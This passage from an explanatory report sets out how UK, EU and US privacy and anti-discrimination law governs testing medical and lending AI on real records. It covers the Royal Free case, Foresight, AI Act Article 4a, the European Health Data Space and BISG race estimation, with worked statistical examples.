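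The argument resumed in 2018, when the law firm Linklaters completed the audit. Linklaters argued that testing was part of direct care, and that a disclosure breaches confidence only if it would trouble a reasonable health professional's conscience. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, rejected both claims (National Data Guardian, 2018). She wrote that confidentiality should depend on what patients expect, and that Linklaters had relied heavily on a case that concerned anonymised data and was decided before the Human Rights Act took effect. She acknowledged that only the courts can rule on the duty of confidence.

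### What a lawful test could have looked like

The ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* called the shortcomings avoidable. The trust assessed the privacy risks only after DeepMind had the data. An earlier assessment would have forced somebody to ask which parts of the test needed real patient records. Checking the wireless connection didn't need them, and synthetic records could have exposed many display faults. Comparing Streams with the hospital's own systems required real records, though probably far fewer than 1.6 million.

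The prototype produced alerts only for inpatients and emergency patients, so the trust could have told people arriving during those 13 days about the test, asked for their consent and loaded only their histories. If 500 new patients a day had agreed, staff would have had 6,500 records to compare, about 0.4% of the number DeepMind received. If every record had matched, staff could have used the rule of three to put the true rate of faulty records below about 1 in 2,200. The trust could have looked for rarer faults by inviting patients with complicated histories, such as transplant recipients.

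This plan is slower because it loads histories one at a time instead of copying everything in advance, and some emergency patients are too ill to be asked for consent. For such cases, section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 is similar to the American waiver. It lets the authorities set aside the duty of confidence for medical purposes when seeking consent is impractical. To use it, the trust would have had to explain to independent reviewers why it needed so many records.

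The ICO's reasoning also restricts testing most before any patient is at risk, which gives hospitals an odd incentive to test after launch instead. Caldicott noted that, by custom, implied consent covers "local clinical audit" as well as direct care. If the Ohio hospital's chatbot were in use in London, the pharmacist could probably review the warfarin exchange as part of an audit. But the hospital would need another legal basis to run the same chatbot over old patient messages before launch and find the failure before it reached anybody.

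### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. He brought a *representative action*, in which one person sues for a group without each member having to join, provided they all have the "same interest" in the claim. A High Court judge threw the case out in May 2023. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024).

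Patients' privacy claims differed in strength. Someone treated for HIV has a stronger claim than someone who came in once with a sprained wrist. To give 1.6 million people the same claim, their lawyers had to leave out individual details and rely only on what was true of everyone. The group could therefore win only if the patient with the sprained wrist could. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains that the judge had to ask whether the "lowest common denominator" member would fail. The appeal judges did not accept that every item of patient information carries a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Law360's *England and Wales Court of Appeal upholds strike-out of Prismall v Google/DeepMind* (2024).

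The court's decision is compatible with the ICO's ruling. The ICO asked whether patients would generally expect such a use of their records, while the court asked whether every member of the group had a realistic claim for damages. A patient with a sensitive record could still sue alone, though few would risk the legal costs. The judgment probably ends this kind of group claim over personal data, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025). As in Dinerstein's case in Chicago, the litigation ended without a ruling on whether the hospital had handled the records lawfully, which leaves such decisions mostly to regulators.

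### Foresight

The next big dispute was over a model that does learn from patients. Researchers at University College London and King's College London turned people's coded medical histories into sequences of events and trained a model, Foresight, to predict the next event, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. They started from Meta's language model Llama 2, according to Ball (2025), *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*. The records covered about 57 million people in England and stayed in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved researchers can analyse records but can't take copies away.

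Some of the data came from GP records that NHS England had collected for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that anyone was training an AI model on the records. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reported that NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer investigated. NHS England maintained that privacy was central to the project and that strict controls kept the data secure.

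NHS England calls the records "de-identified", but they are pseudonymised and so still personal data. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, gives the example of a woman who has had three children. Her record includes the dates of the births, and that combination is almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows the dates could find her and read every other diagnosis. The secure environment makes this harder, but it does not settle whether researchers could use Covid records to build a model for predicting heart attacks.

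The complaint also alleged that Foresight had skipped the independent reviews that NHS England promises for projects using GP data. Health Data Research UK, the charity behind the wider research programme, had approved projects through its own board. That June, NHS England sent the programme's pending projects to its usual advisers, who declined to support most of them, according to medConfidential, which cites the published minutes.

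The ICO also looked into Foresight. Its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it. The main public account of the ICO's conclusions is in *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a hostile party. *The Adolescent Health Study* says the ICO found that NHS England, not the charity, was the controller, and accepted the description of Foresight as a Covid project.

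In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential quotes. They had trained several versions of Foresight, one on the full dataset, and had begun measuring how well it predicted Covid-related outcomes. They had not yet asked NHS England to check any of those results for release when the pause began. The pause therefore stopped both the training and the evaluation, and outsiders still cannot see how often the model is wrong or for whom.

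medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can do all the necessary safety testing inside the secure environment and release only the findings. That would protect the records, but the testing would still need an approved purpose. A new government direction in 2026 allows uses of the GP data beyond Covid, which may make approval easier to obtain. According to medConfidential, nobody has submitted Foresight for it, and in late 2026 the project remains paused.

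## The European Union: testing medical AI for bias with health data

In the European Union, a developer who wants to find out which patients a model is most often wrong about may need information that the hospital never recorded.

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells a hospital a triage model that uses the arrival nurse's note, the patient's age and the vital signs to rank how urgently each patient should see a doctor. One nurse complains that it ranks patients of North African descent too low. She suspects that notes are shorter when a relative has to interpret, and that the model treats a short note as a sign of a minor problem. The hospital is in a country that, like France, generally leaves ethnicity out of medical records, so the developer can't group patients by ethnicity and count the errors in each group.

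### How an average hides the gap

Suppose 2,400 of the hospital's emergency patients turn out to be seriously ill in a year, and 120 of them are of North African descent. The model wrongly ranks 20% of those 120 as non-urgent, compared with 10% of the others. It therefore misses 24 patients in the smaller group and 228 in the larger, or 10.5% of all seriously ill patients. That is only half a percentage point more than if it missed 10% of both groups, even though seriously ill patients of North African descent are twice as likely to be missed.

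If every record had a label, the developer could compare the two rates. The uncertainty (standard error) of the gap between them is roughly

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p is a group's miss rate and n is its number of seriously ill patients. Here the uncertainty is 3.7 percentage points, so the true gap of 10 points is 2.7 times as large. A conventional significance test requires a ratio of about 2 and would detect this gap roughly three times in four. But if reception staff ask patients about their ethnic origin and only one in five answers, the smaller group shrinks to 24. The uncertainty rises to 8.3 points, and the test misses the gap about three times in four. To get back to 120, the developer would need answers from five such hospitals.

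The developer can check part of the nurse's theory by inventing a note, shortening it and seeing whether the patient's rank drops. A drop would show that the model can make the mistake but, as with other red-teaming, not how many real patients it misses.

### The GDPR's two locks

Anyone using these records must satisfy two articles of the GDPR. Article 6 requires a *lawful basis* for any use of personal data and lists six. A private developer would probably rely on *legitimate interests*, which requires the developer to have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the patients' interests do not outweigh its own. A public hospital can't use that basis for its official tasks and would normally cite its public duty to provide care.

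Article 9 is harder to satisfy. It prohibits the use of *special categories* of data, which include health and ethnic origin, unless one of ten exceptions applies. One is explicit consent. Others cover running health services, the safety of care and medical devices, scientific research, and substantial public interest. Most of these depend on an EU or national law that authorises the use, so a test that is lawful in one country may not qualify for an exception in another.

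Article 9 still applies when a developer guesses ethnicity from surnames, as American lenders do. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. The same problem arises when the developer uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Country of birth also misses patients whose grandparents were the ones who migrated.

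Two further principles apply even when both articles are satisfied. Under *purpose limitation*, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Patients gave the hospital their details for treatment, and testing a company's product is a different purpose. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible if suitable safeguards are in place, so much the same argument arises as under HIPAA over whether product testing is research. *Data minimisation* works much like HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. To measure the gap, the developer needs only the model's ranking, whether the patient proved seriously ill, and the group. Finding the cause requires reading the nurses' notes, which are far more revealing.

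### Article 10(5) of the AI Act, now Article 4a

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that clinical AI is high-risk when a medical device needs an outside conformity assessment and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. The act also lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. A developer barred from processing data on ethnicity would struggle to do this.

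Article 10(5) of the original act therefore let these developers process special categories of data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 lawmakers carried its conditions into a new Article 4a. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls bias detection a substantial public interest, which links the permission to one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. The developer still needs a lawful basis under Article 6. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out six conditions, all of which the developer must meet:

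| Condition | In the triage test |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | Invented notes can reveal the weakness but not the number of patients it affects |
| Technical limits on reuse, and up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and the file cannot feed the developer's other projects |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality open the file |
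| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | The developer does the analysis itself |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The labels do not stay in a permanent test set |
| A written record of why the data was strictly necessary | The developer explains why invented notes and overall figures fell short |

The first condition is probably easy to meet here. Synthetic records generated from the hospital's data would also lack ethnicity data unless somebody added it by assumption, and the test results would then reflect that assumption.

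The ban on access by other parties is harder to work with because, read literally, it stops the developer from showing the labelled records to an independent auditor or outside red team, who might be more willing to find fault. A contractor working under the developer's instructions may not count as another party, but the article does not specify this.

Deleting the labels is also a problem because a later update can bring the bias back, and the developer would then have to collect the labels again to check for it. The developer could argue that it has not finished correcting the bias while the model keeps changing. But that argument would justify keeping the labels for as long as the product is on sale, and a regulator might well reject it.

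The 2026 regulation widened the permission. Article 10(5) covered only developers of high-risk systems, whereas Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, such as the hospital, and the developers and users of other AI. Those newly covered may use the permission only to look for biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked that such processing still be allowed only where "strictly necessary", and the final text keeps that phrase. Developers of high-risk systems can use the permission to prepare before their own duties apply.

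The permission does not oblige anyone to supply the data, so the hospital may refuse and patients may decline to answer. It also covers only bias. A European developer can't rely on Article 4a to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to patients on warfarin, because advice that is equally bad for everyone is not biased. The same regulation does protect red-teaming by name elsewhere. Its preamble says that the new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not stop legitimate testing of whether a system complies. Article 4a has no similar allowance for red-teaming with patient records.

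### The European Health Data Space

Under the GDPR and the AI Act, a hospital may share records for testing but can usually refuse. A 2025 regulation creating the European Health Data Space will change this by requiring *health data holders*, such as hospitals, to make records available for *secondary use*, meaning uses other than the patient's own care. Individuals and very small firms are exempt unless a country decides otherwise. National *health data access bodies* will decide who gets the data.

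The permitted purposes include the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in AI systems and medical devices. A company's testing falls under scientific research that contributes to public health or ensures high standards of quality and safety in care. Only public bodies and their contractors may use the data for public health surveillance, a separate purpose that includes patient safety work. The regulation bans some uses, such as advertising and decisions that give people worse insurance or credit because of their health data.

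The triage developer could apply in two ways. If the hospitals have stored the model's rankings, the developer can submit a *health data request* and receive only statistics, in this case a small table of missed patients by group. The access body has three months to assess the request and should, where possible, answer within another three. Because the developer never sees individual records, it can use the table to confirm the nurse's complaint but not to explain it.

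To run a new version of the model or read the notes, the developer needs a *data permit*. The application must name the people who will have access, explain the purpose and expected benefit, and describe the safeguards. The access body supplies anonymised data unless the developer shows that this would not be enough. In that case it supplies pseudonymised data, and only the access body or a trusted third party holds the key. A decision takes three months, or six for a complex application. The access body should then provide the records within two months of receiving them from the hospitals. One application can cover hospitals in several countries, which would help with a group as small as 24 patients.

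The developer works inside a *secure processing environment*, which logs who does what and resembles the NHS system used for Foresight. The developer may take out only non-personal data, and the access body checks each download, so an engineer can read a note that misled the model but can't download it as a failure case. Taking personal data out, or trying to identify patients, can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

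A developer can hold a permit for ten years and ask to renew it once, so it could test each update against the same records without applying again. That would suit a library of failure cases well. But if the records include ethnicity under Article 4a, the developer may have to delete the ethnicity labels long before the permit expires. Lawmakers wrote the two sets of rules separately, and regulators have yet to work out how they apply together.

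Patients may opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and may reverse the decision later. An opt-out doesn't affect permits already granted. Countries may override opt-outs for public bodies and others carrying out public health tasks, under strict conditions, but an ordinary company testing its own product would not qualify. For bias testing, differences in opt-out rates between groups matter more than the total number of opt-outs. If 30% of the North African group opted out, the hospital's 120 relevant patients would fall to 84, and the chance of detecting the gap would drop from roughly 77% to 62%. The remaining 84 might also differ from those who opted out, as with signed authorisations under HIPAA.

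The rules on secondary use do not apply until 26 March 2029. They extend to data on social and environmental influences on health, and to data from research cohorts and surveys, on 26 March 2031. In a country whose medical records omit ethnicity, these later collections are the most likely place to find it. Access bodies can provide only data that has been recorded, but the regulation lets applicants bring their own data into the secure environment. The developer could therefore survey consenting patients and ask for their answers to be matched to the records. The access body or the trusted third party would have to do the matching, because no one else holds the key.

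American developers face a further restriction, because the regulation allows applicants based outside the EU only if their country joins the system or gives EU applicants comparable access to its own health data.

### Coded records after EDPS v SRB

If the developer's copy of the records were not personal data, the GDPR would not apply to its work on that copy, which would make the work much easier. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a failed Spanish bank and made it somewhat more plausible that such a copy is not personal data.

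The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte after replacing the names with codes. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged the decision in court.

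The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, explains that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every person. If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient, which lawyers call the *relative* approach. The court still ruled against the Single Resolution Board (SRB) on its duty to inform people, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. The court sent the case back to a lower court, where both sides withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. The judgment concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way.

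If the hospital sends coded triage records to the developer and keeps the key, the records remain personal data for the hospital. The hospital needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception to send them, and it must tell patients who will receive them. The Royal Free would have broken these rules. The GDPR may not apply to the developer if it has no reasonable means of identifying anybody. But a developer that also maintains the hospital's software may be able to look patients up, and would then find it hard to argue that it can't identify them.

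The ethnic label weakens the claim further. The hospital has about ten seriously ill emergency patients of North African descent a month. If the record also gives sex and an age band, it could easily describe one man in his eighties whose neighbours saw the ambulance. The bias test needs this detail, but it makes the file more likely to count as personal data.

### When the model itself is personal data

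After finding the gap, the developer may want to retrain the model on records inside the secure environment. It can take the retrained model out only if the model is not personal data. Models can memorise training records, so the access body can't assume this one is safe to release.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that somebody could extract the personal data of people in the training data directly from it, including by statistical methods. The risk that answers to queries could reveal their data, whether or not anybody was looking for it, must also be insignificant. The board said regulators should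 consider all the means of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A triage model that returns a rank from 1 to 5 reveals little in each answer, so it has a better chance of passing than a model that drafts notes. But someone with a copy of the model can also examine its weights (its internal numbers). A hospital that keeps the model on its own computers therefore takes a smaller risk than a developer that publishes it.

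The board expects developers to document how they limited the risk and to test the model against known attacks, including attempts to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. These tests are red-teaming for privacy. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that language models can produce passages that match a real text they never trained on. To tell a leak from a coincidence, the tester has to compare the output with the training records. Showing that a model contains no personal data therefore requires lawful access to the personal data used to train it.

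The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, the breach can affect whether using it is lawful, and a hospital that buys it should check how the developer made it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not govern its use, although regulators can still penalise the original training. The board did not analyse Article 9, which makes the opinion less useful for medical AI, where the health exception is usually the harder requirement to meet.

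### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The part amending the AI Act, including Article 4a, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The part that would amend the GDPR was still a proposal in December 2026.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and to decide, through later regulations, when pseudonymised data stops being personal. It also proposed Article 88c, which would confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests, and an exception in Article 9 for sensitive data left over in AI training material. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the EDPB and the EDPS objected to giving the Commission the power to decide what falls outside data protection law.

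The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. It also kept an article on AI, now numbered 88bis, and included safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data to train models. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, but people would keep a right to object.

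Ministers argue that simpler rules will cut costs and help European firms compete. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, supported both the article on legitimate interests and the exception for leftover sensitive data. Without the exception, a strict reading of Article 9 could make a large collection of conversations unusable, because people mention their illnesses in all sorts of conversations and no filter will remove every mention. Some businesses think the Council has already conceded too much. The Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained that the reform had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

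Privacy groups were pleased with part of the retreat. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), written by a network of digital rights organisations about an earlier Council text, welcomed the removal of the changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research. They object most to the AI article. noyb's *AI*, a statement from the campaign group led by Max Schrems, calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would typically override people's right to privacy. It adds that the promised safeguards repeat duties companies already have. The EDPB and the EDPS considered the article unnecessary, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Opinion 28/2024 had already accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests if they pass the usual test.

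For hospital records, both sides probably overstate what the AI article would do. It concerns Article 6, but the triage developer's main difficulty is Article 9. The proposed exception for leftover data may not help either, because a file of triage notes consists entirely of health data. The reform could matter much more to the developer of a general chatbot, whose users might mention in passing that they take warfarin. That developer could gain a firmer right to train on such conversations, and noyb's warning applies most directly to that case. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate the final text with the Council.

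## Lending records in the United States: testing for bias without knowing race

An American lender that wants to know whether its software treats Black and white applicants differently faces much the same problem as the European triage developer, because its files rarely record applicants' race. European privacy law restricts the use of ethnic data, with an exception for bias tests, whereas an American anti-discrimination rule generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race.

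Suppose a lender in Georgia uses an AI model to approve or refuse personal loans, and wants an outside firm to test it for racial bias. The lender first has to determine whether it may give the firm its files, and then how the firm can compare racial groups when nobody recorded the applicants' race.

### Sharing the loan files

Regulation P implements the privacy provisions of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for most lenders. A lender normally has to notify customers and give them a reasonable chance to opt out before it shares their non-public information with an unaffiliated company. eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011) lists exceptions that cover most ordinary testing. Auditors, lawyers and people assessing the lender's compliance with industry standards can receive files even if customers object. A vendor working for the lender can also receive them despite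 objections, if customers have received the lender's privacy notice and the contract bars the vendor from using the data for anything else.

Anyone who receives data under an exception may use it only for the activity the exception covers. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, says in *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* that a company that receives a customer list to process accounts can't use it for its own marketing. By the same reasoning, the testing firm could share the Georgia files with a subcontractor on the same audit, but it couldn't add them to a benchmark or train its own credit model on them.

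Outside the exceptions, Regulation P is more permissive than HIPAA. Once customers have had notice and a chance to opt out, the lender may share the data of anyone who hasn't opted out. The recipient may use it for its own purposes, including product development, unless another law or the contract forbids it. A hospital's vendor would need each patient's signature to use patient data this way. State law can be stricter, and Regulation P doesn't cover business loans.

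The regulation also does not cover "blind data", records without names, addresses, account numbers or other personal identifiers. These records can keep loan dates, whereas Safe Harbor would not allow a patient's treatment dates. But the usual method of guessing race needs a surname and an address, so the lender must either share those under an exception or guess race itself and send the firm only the results.

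### Asking applicants about race

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally bars lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). The ban makes it harder for loan officers to discriminate, but also harder for anyone to check afterwards whether they did. Mortgages are the main exception, since lenders generally have to ask applicants about race and report the answers to the government. Some small-business lenders must also collect this information, although KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the CFPB has narrowed that requirement.

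For other loans, a lender may ask applicants about their race as part of a *self-test*, a voluntary study to check its compliance with the act. It must tell applicants that they needn't answer and that the law forbids discriminating against them for answering or refusing. It must also tell them if it plans to guess their race from surname or appearance when they don't answer.

The results of a self-test are privileged, so regulators and applicants generally can't use them to prove a violation of the act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* limits the privilege to tests that produce facts the lender could not get from its existing files. Surveying real applicants qualifies, and so does sending in fictitious ones, much as a red-teamer might send a chatbot two invented patients who differ only in name. A statistical analysis of old loan files does not qualify,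 so a lender that guesses race from the names in its files and finds a gap can't claim the self-test privilege, though it may be able to claim another protection, such as attorney-client privilege.

To keep the privilege, the lender must also take steps to correct the cause and effects of any violation that the test shows probably occurred. It can show the results to an outside compliance consultant without losing the privilege, but publishing them would end it.

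### Less reason to look

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised *disparate impact*, under which a policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group, even unintentionally. A model can have this effect without using race as an input, for instance by penalising a type of bank account that Black customers are more likely to hold. The lender could defend a policy that met a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory policy would have met the same need.

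The CFPB removed this "effects test" in a rule that took effect on 21 July, and now holds that the act doesn't authorise such claims. It adopted the rule as proposed after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the change, traces the old wording to 1977. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, and the rule can't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

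The change matters for testing because lenders have tested largely in response to regulators. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people working in or around fair lending, found that government examinations had mainly driven compliance work. Lenders had baseline anti-discrimination practices that other industries mostly lacked, but they varied widely in how they tested and searched for less discriminatory models. If examiners stop asking about unintended gaps, the Georgia lender has less reason to pay for a test, even though the law still permits it.

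### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The usual substitute for asking is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The last term is the share of a group's members nationwide who live in that place. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the final step is to divide each product by the sum of the products. Both terms come from US census data.

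The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are independent within each group. For example, Black people with one surname would have to be as likely to live in a given suburb as Black people with any other surname. Families and migrants from the same region often settle near one another, so the independence assumption is at best approximately true.

A hypothetical applicant is a Black woman who lives in a wealthy suburb. In this example, 50% of people with her surname are Black, 44% are white and 6% belong to other groups. Her census area has 1,350 white residents, 75 Black residents and 75 others. The national figures, in round numbers, are 200 million white residents, 40 million Black residents and 100 million others.

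| Group | P(group given surname) | P(place given group), per million | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.44 | 1,350 / 200 = 6.75 | 2.97 | 75% |
| Black | 0.50 | 75 / 40 = 1.875 | 0.94 | 24% |
| Other | 0.06 | 75 / 100 = 0.75 | 0.045 | 1% |

Based on her surname alone, she is slightly more likely to be Black than white, but adding her address makes her more likely to be white. If she moved to an area with 750 Black residents, 600 white residents and 150 others, the same calculation would give an 87% probability that she is Black.

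A tester can use these numbers in two ways. The *threshold* method assigns each applicant to a group if the probability for that group is above a cut-off, often 50% or 80%. The *weighting* method instead counts this woman as 0.24 of a Black applicant and 0.75 of a white one.

### What the errors do to a measured gap

Florida records voters' self-reported race, which lets researchers check BISG's accuracy. *STRATA* (2025), a paper proposing an alternative, puts the method's error rate there at 15.1%. It also cites earlier research showing that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white, as it did the woman in the suburb. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census surname list that BISG uses omits many minority surnames because it covers only names that occur at least 100 times.

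Suppose the Georgia lender has 1,000 Black applicants and 4,000 white ones, and approves 60% of the first group and 80% of the second. BISG labels 300 of the Black applicants as white and 100 of the white applicants as Black, so it is right 92% of the time. If the mislabelled applicants are approved at the same rates as the rest of their groups, the measured approval rates are 62.5% and 78.6%, a gap of about 16 points instead of the true 20.

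But the mislabelled people may not be typical. Suppose the 300 mislabelled Black applicants live in richer areas, and the lender approves 74% of them and 54% of the other 700. Then the measured gap is 22 points, larger than the true one. A tester who knows only that the labels are 92% accurate can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small, so there is no standard correction to apply.

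In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that large errors in predicting race for Black Americans reduced measured racial disparities in small-business loan approval by 43%. At that rate, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.7. The distortion was greater for traditional lenders than for online ones. They also estimated that regulating by self-identified race instead of predicted race would increase lending to Black borrowers but shift it towards affluent areas, where the prediction method misses Black borrowers most often.

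Examiners often use regression to compare applicants with similar incomes and credit histories, instead of comparing raw approval rates. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that guessed race can still distort these comparisons, even when the guesses look accurate for individual applicants.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) found that standard ways of using BISG often understate disparities, and introduced a method called BIRDiE that combines the BISG probabilities with the outcomes in a statistical model. BIRDiE assumes, roughly, that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This is plausible for a loan model that never reads names, but it would be a poor assumption for the triage model if, within one ethnic group, surname is related to whether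 a patient needs an interpreter.

### Supervised tests in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has encouraged firms to test AI with synthetic data and, under supervision, with real customers. It convened an expert group on synthetic data, which published a first report in 2024 on uses such as testing open-banking models and preventing payment fraud, and a second in August 2025 on governance. According to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Report* (2025), the group warned that synthetic data may not remove all privacy risks and that firms need to manage bias repeatedly. Synthetic copies of the Georgia lender's files would not include race, just as synthetic triage records would not include ethnicity.

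The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is for firms ready to put a system into use. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides technical support. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to the FCA (2026), a second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026, working on products such as credit-score advice and money-laundering checks. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials involve real customers in a controlled setting.

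A supervised firm can ask the FCA for guidance before it repeats the Royal Free's mistake of testing first and finding a legal basis later. The firm still needs its own legal basis, because the FCA can't waive data protection law.

The FCA expects to publish its evaluation of the second group in early 2027, so there are no figures yet on how many faults live testing found that synthetic data had missed. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the scheme. They focus on the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones, accountability, and the resilience of firms' systems, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

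### Medical payments

Financial and medical privacy rules can both apply when a patient pays a bill. The bank's record of a card payment to a heart clinic usually falls outside HIPAA because section 1179 exempts financial institutions when they authorise, process, clear or collect payments. The exemption covers only those activities, so if the clinic also hires the bank to manage its unpaid bills, the bank becomes a business associate for that work. Two AI teams at the bank could then be testing models on data about the same payment, one under Regulation P and the other under HIPAA, and the first couldn't simply use the second's test data.

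A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, generally bars lenders from using medical information to decide who gets credit. Lenders may still consider financial facts such as an unpaid hospital bill, if they treat the bill no worse than a comparable non-medical debt and ignore the person's health. The CFPB issued a rule in January 2025 to remove much of that exception, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that July.

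A tester can check this limit without any patient's records. The tester invents two applicants who are identical except that one owes $900 to a cardiology clinic and the other owes $900 to a garage. If the first applicant gets a lower score, the model penalizes the medical debt more than the garage debt.

### Using the lenders' methods in medicine

American hospitals can ask patients about race, and many already do, so a hospital needs BISG mainly to fill gaps in its records. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) lists health care among the method's existing uses. A hospital could calculate the race probabilities itself, remove the names and addresses, and give a vendor only the probabilities, the model's rankings and the outcomes. If the vendor also needed dates, the hospital could share the file as a limited data set.

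The European triage developer can't do the same. The GDPR restricts the use of inferred ethnicity, and BISG also needs census tables that break down surnames and neighbourhoods by race, which France, for one, doesn't produce.

Even in the United States, the method works worst for small groups, where medical testers most need help. If the hospital in the triage example were American, it might have 120 seriously ill Black patients and a true gap of 10 percentage points in how often the model misses them. If BISG shrank that gap to 5.7 points, as in the small-business study, a significance test would detect it only about one time in three, compared with three in four with correct labels. The real detection rate would probably be lower, because this estimate assumes that guessing race adds no further uncertainty.

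Unlike lenders, hospitals can often measure a model's mistakes directly, because they find out which patients were seriously ill, including those the model ranked as non-urgent. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a gap in approvals doesn't by itself show that the model was wrong about anyone.

An engineer has to read individual cases to repair those mistakes, and BISG is little use for that. A 24% probability that a patient is Black is reasonable to include when estimating a total over thousands of people, but the engineer can't use it to determine whether the patient in a particular nurse's note was Black. A hospital that wants to study such failures has to ask its patients their race.

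Lawmakers could borrow the condition on Regulation B's self-test privilege for medical AI. Regulation B protects a lender's findings only if the lender acts on them, whereas the American statute on patient safety organisations protects a hospital's error reports whether or not the hospital fixes the error. A privilege like Regulation B's would let a hospital test its AI for bias without handing evidence to its opponents in court, but the hospital would lose that protection if it found a dangerous gap and left the model running.

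## OpenAI's health terms: what the company may read, keep and train on

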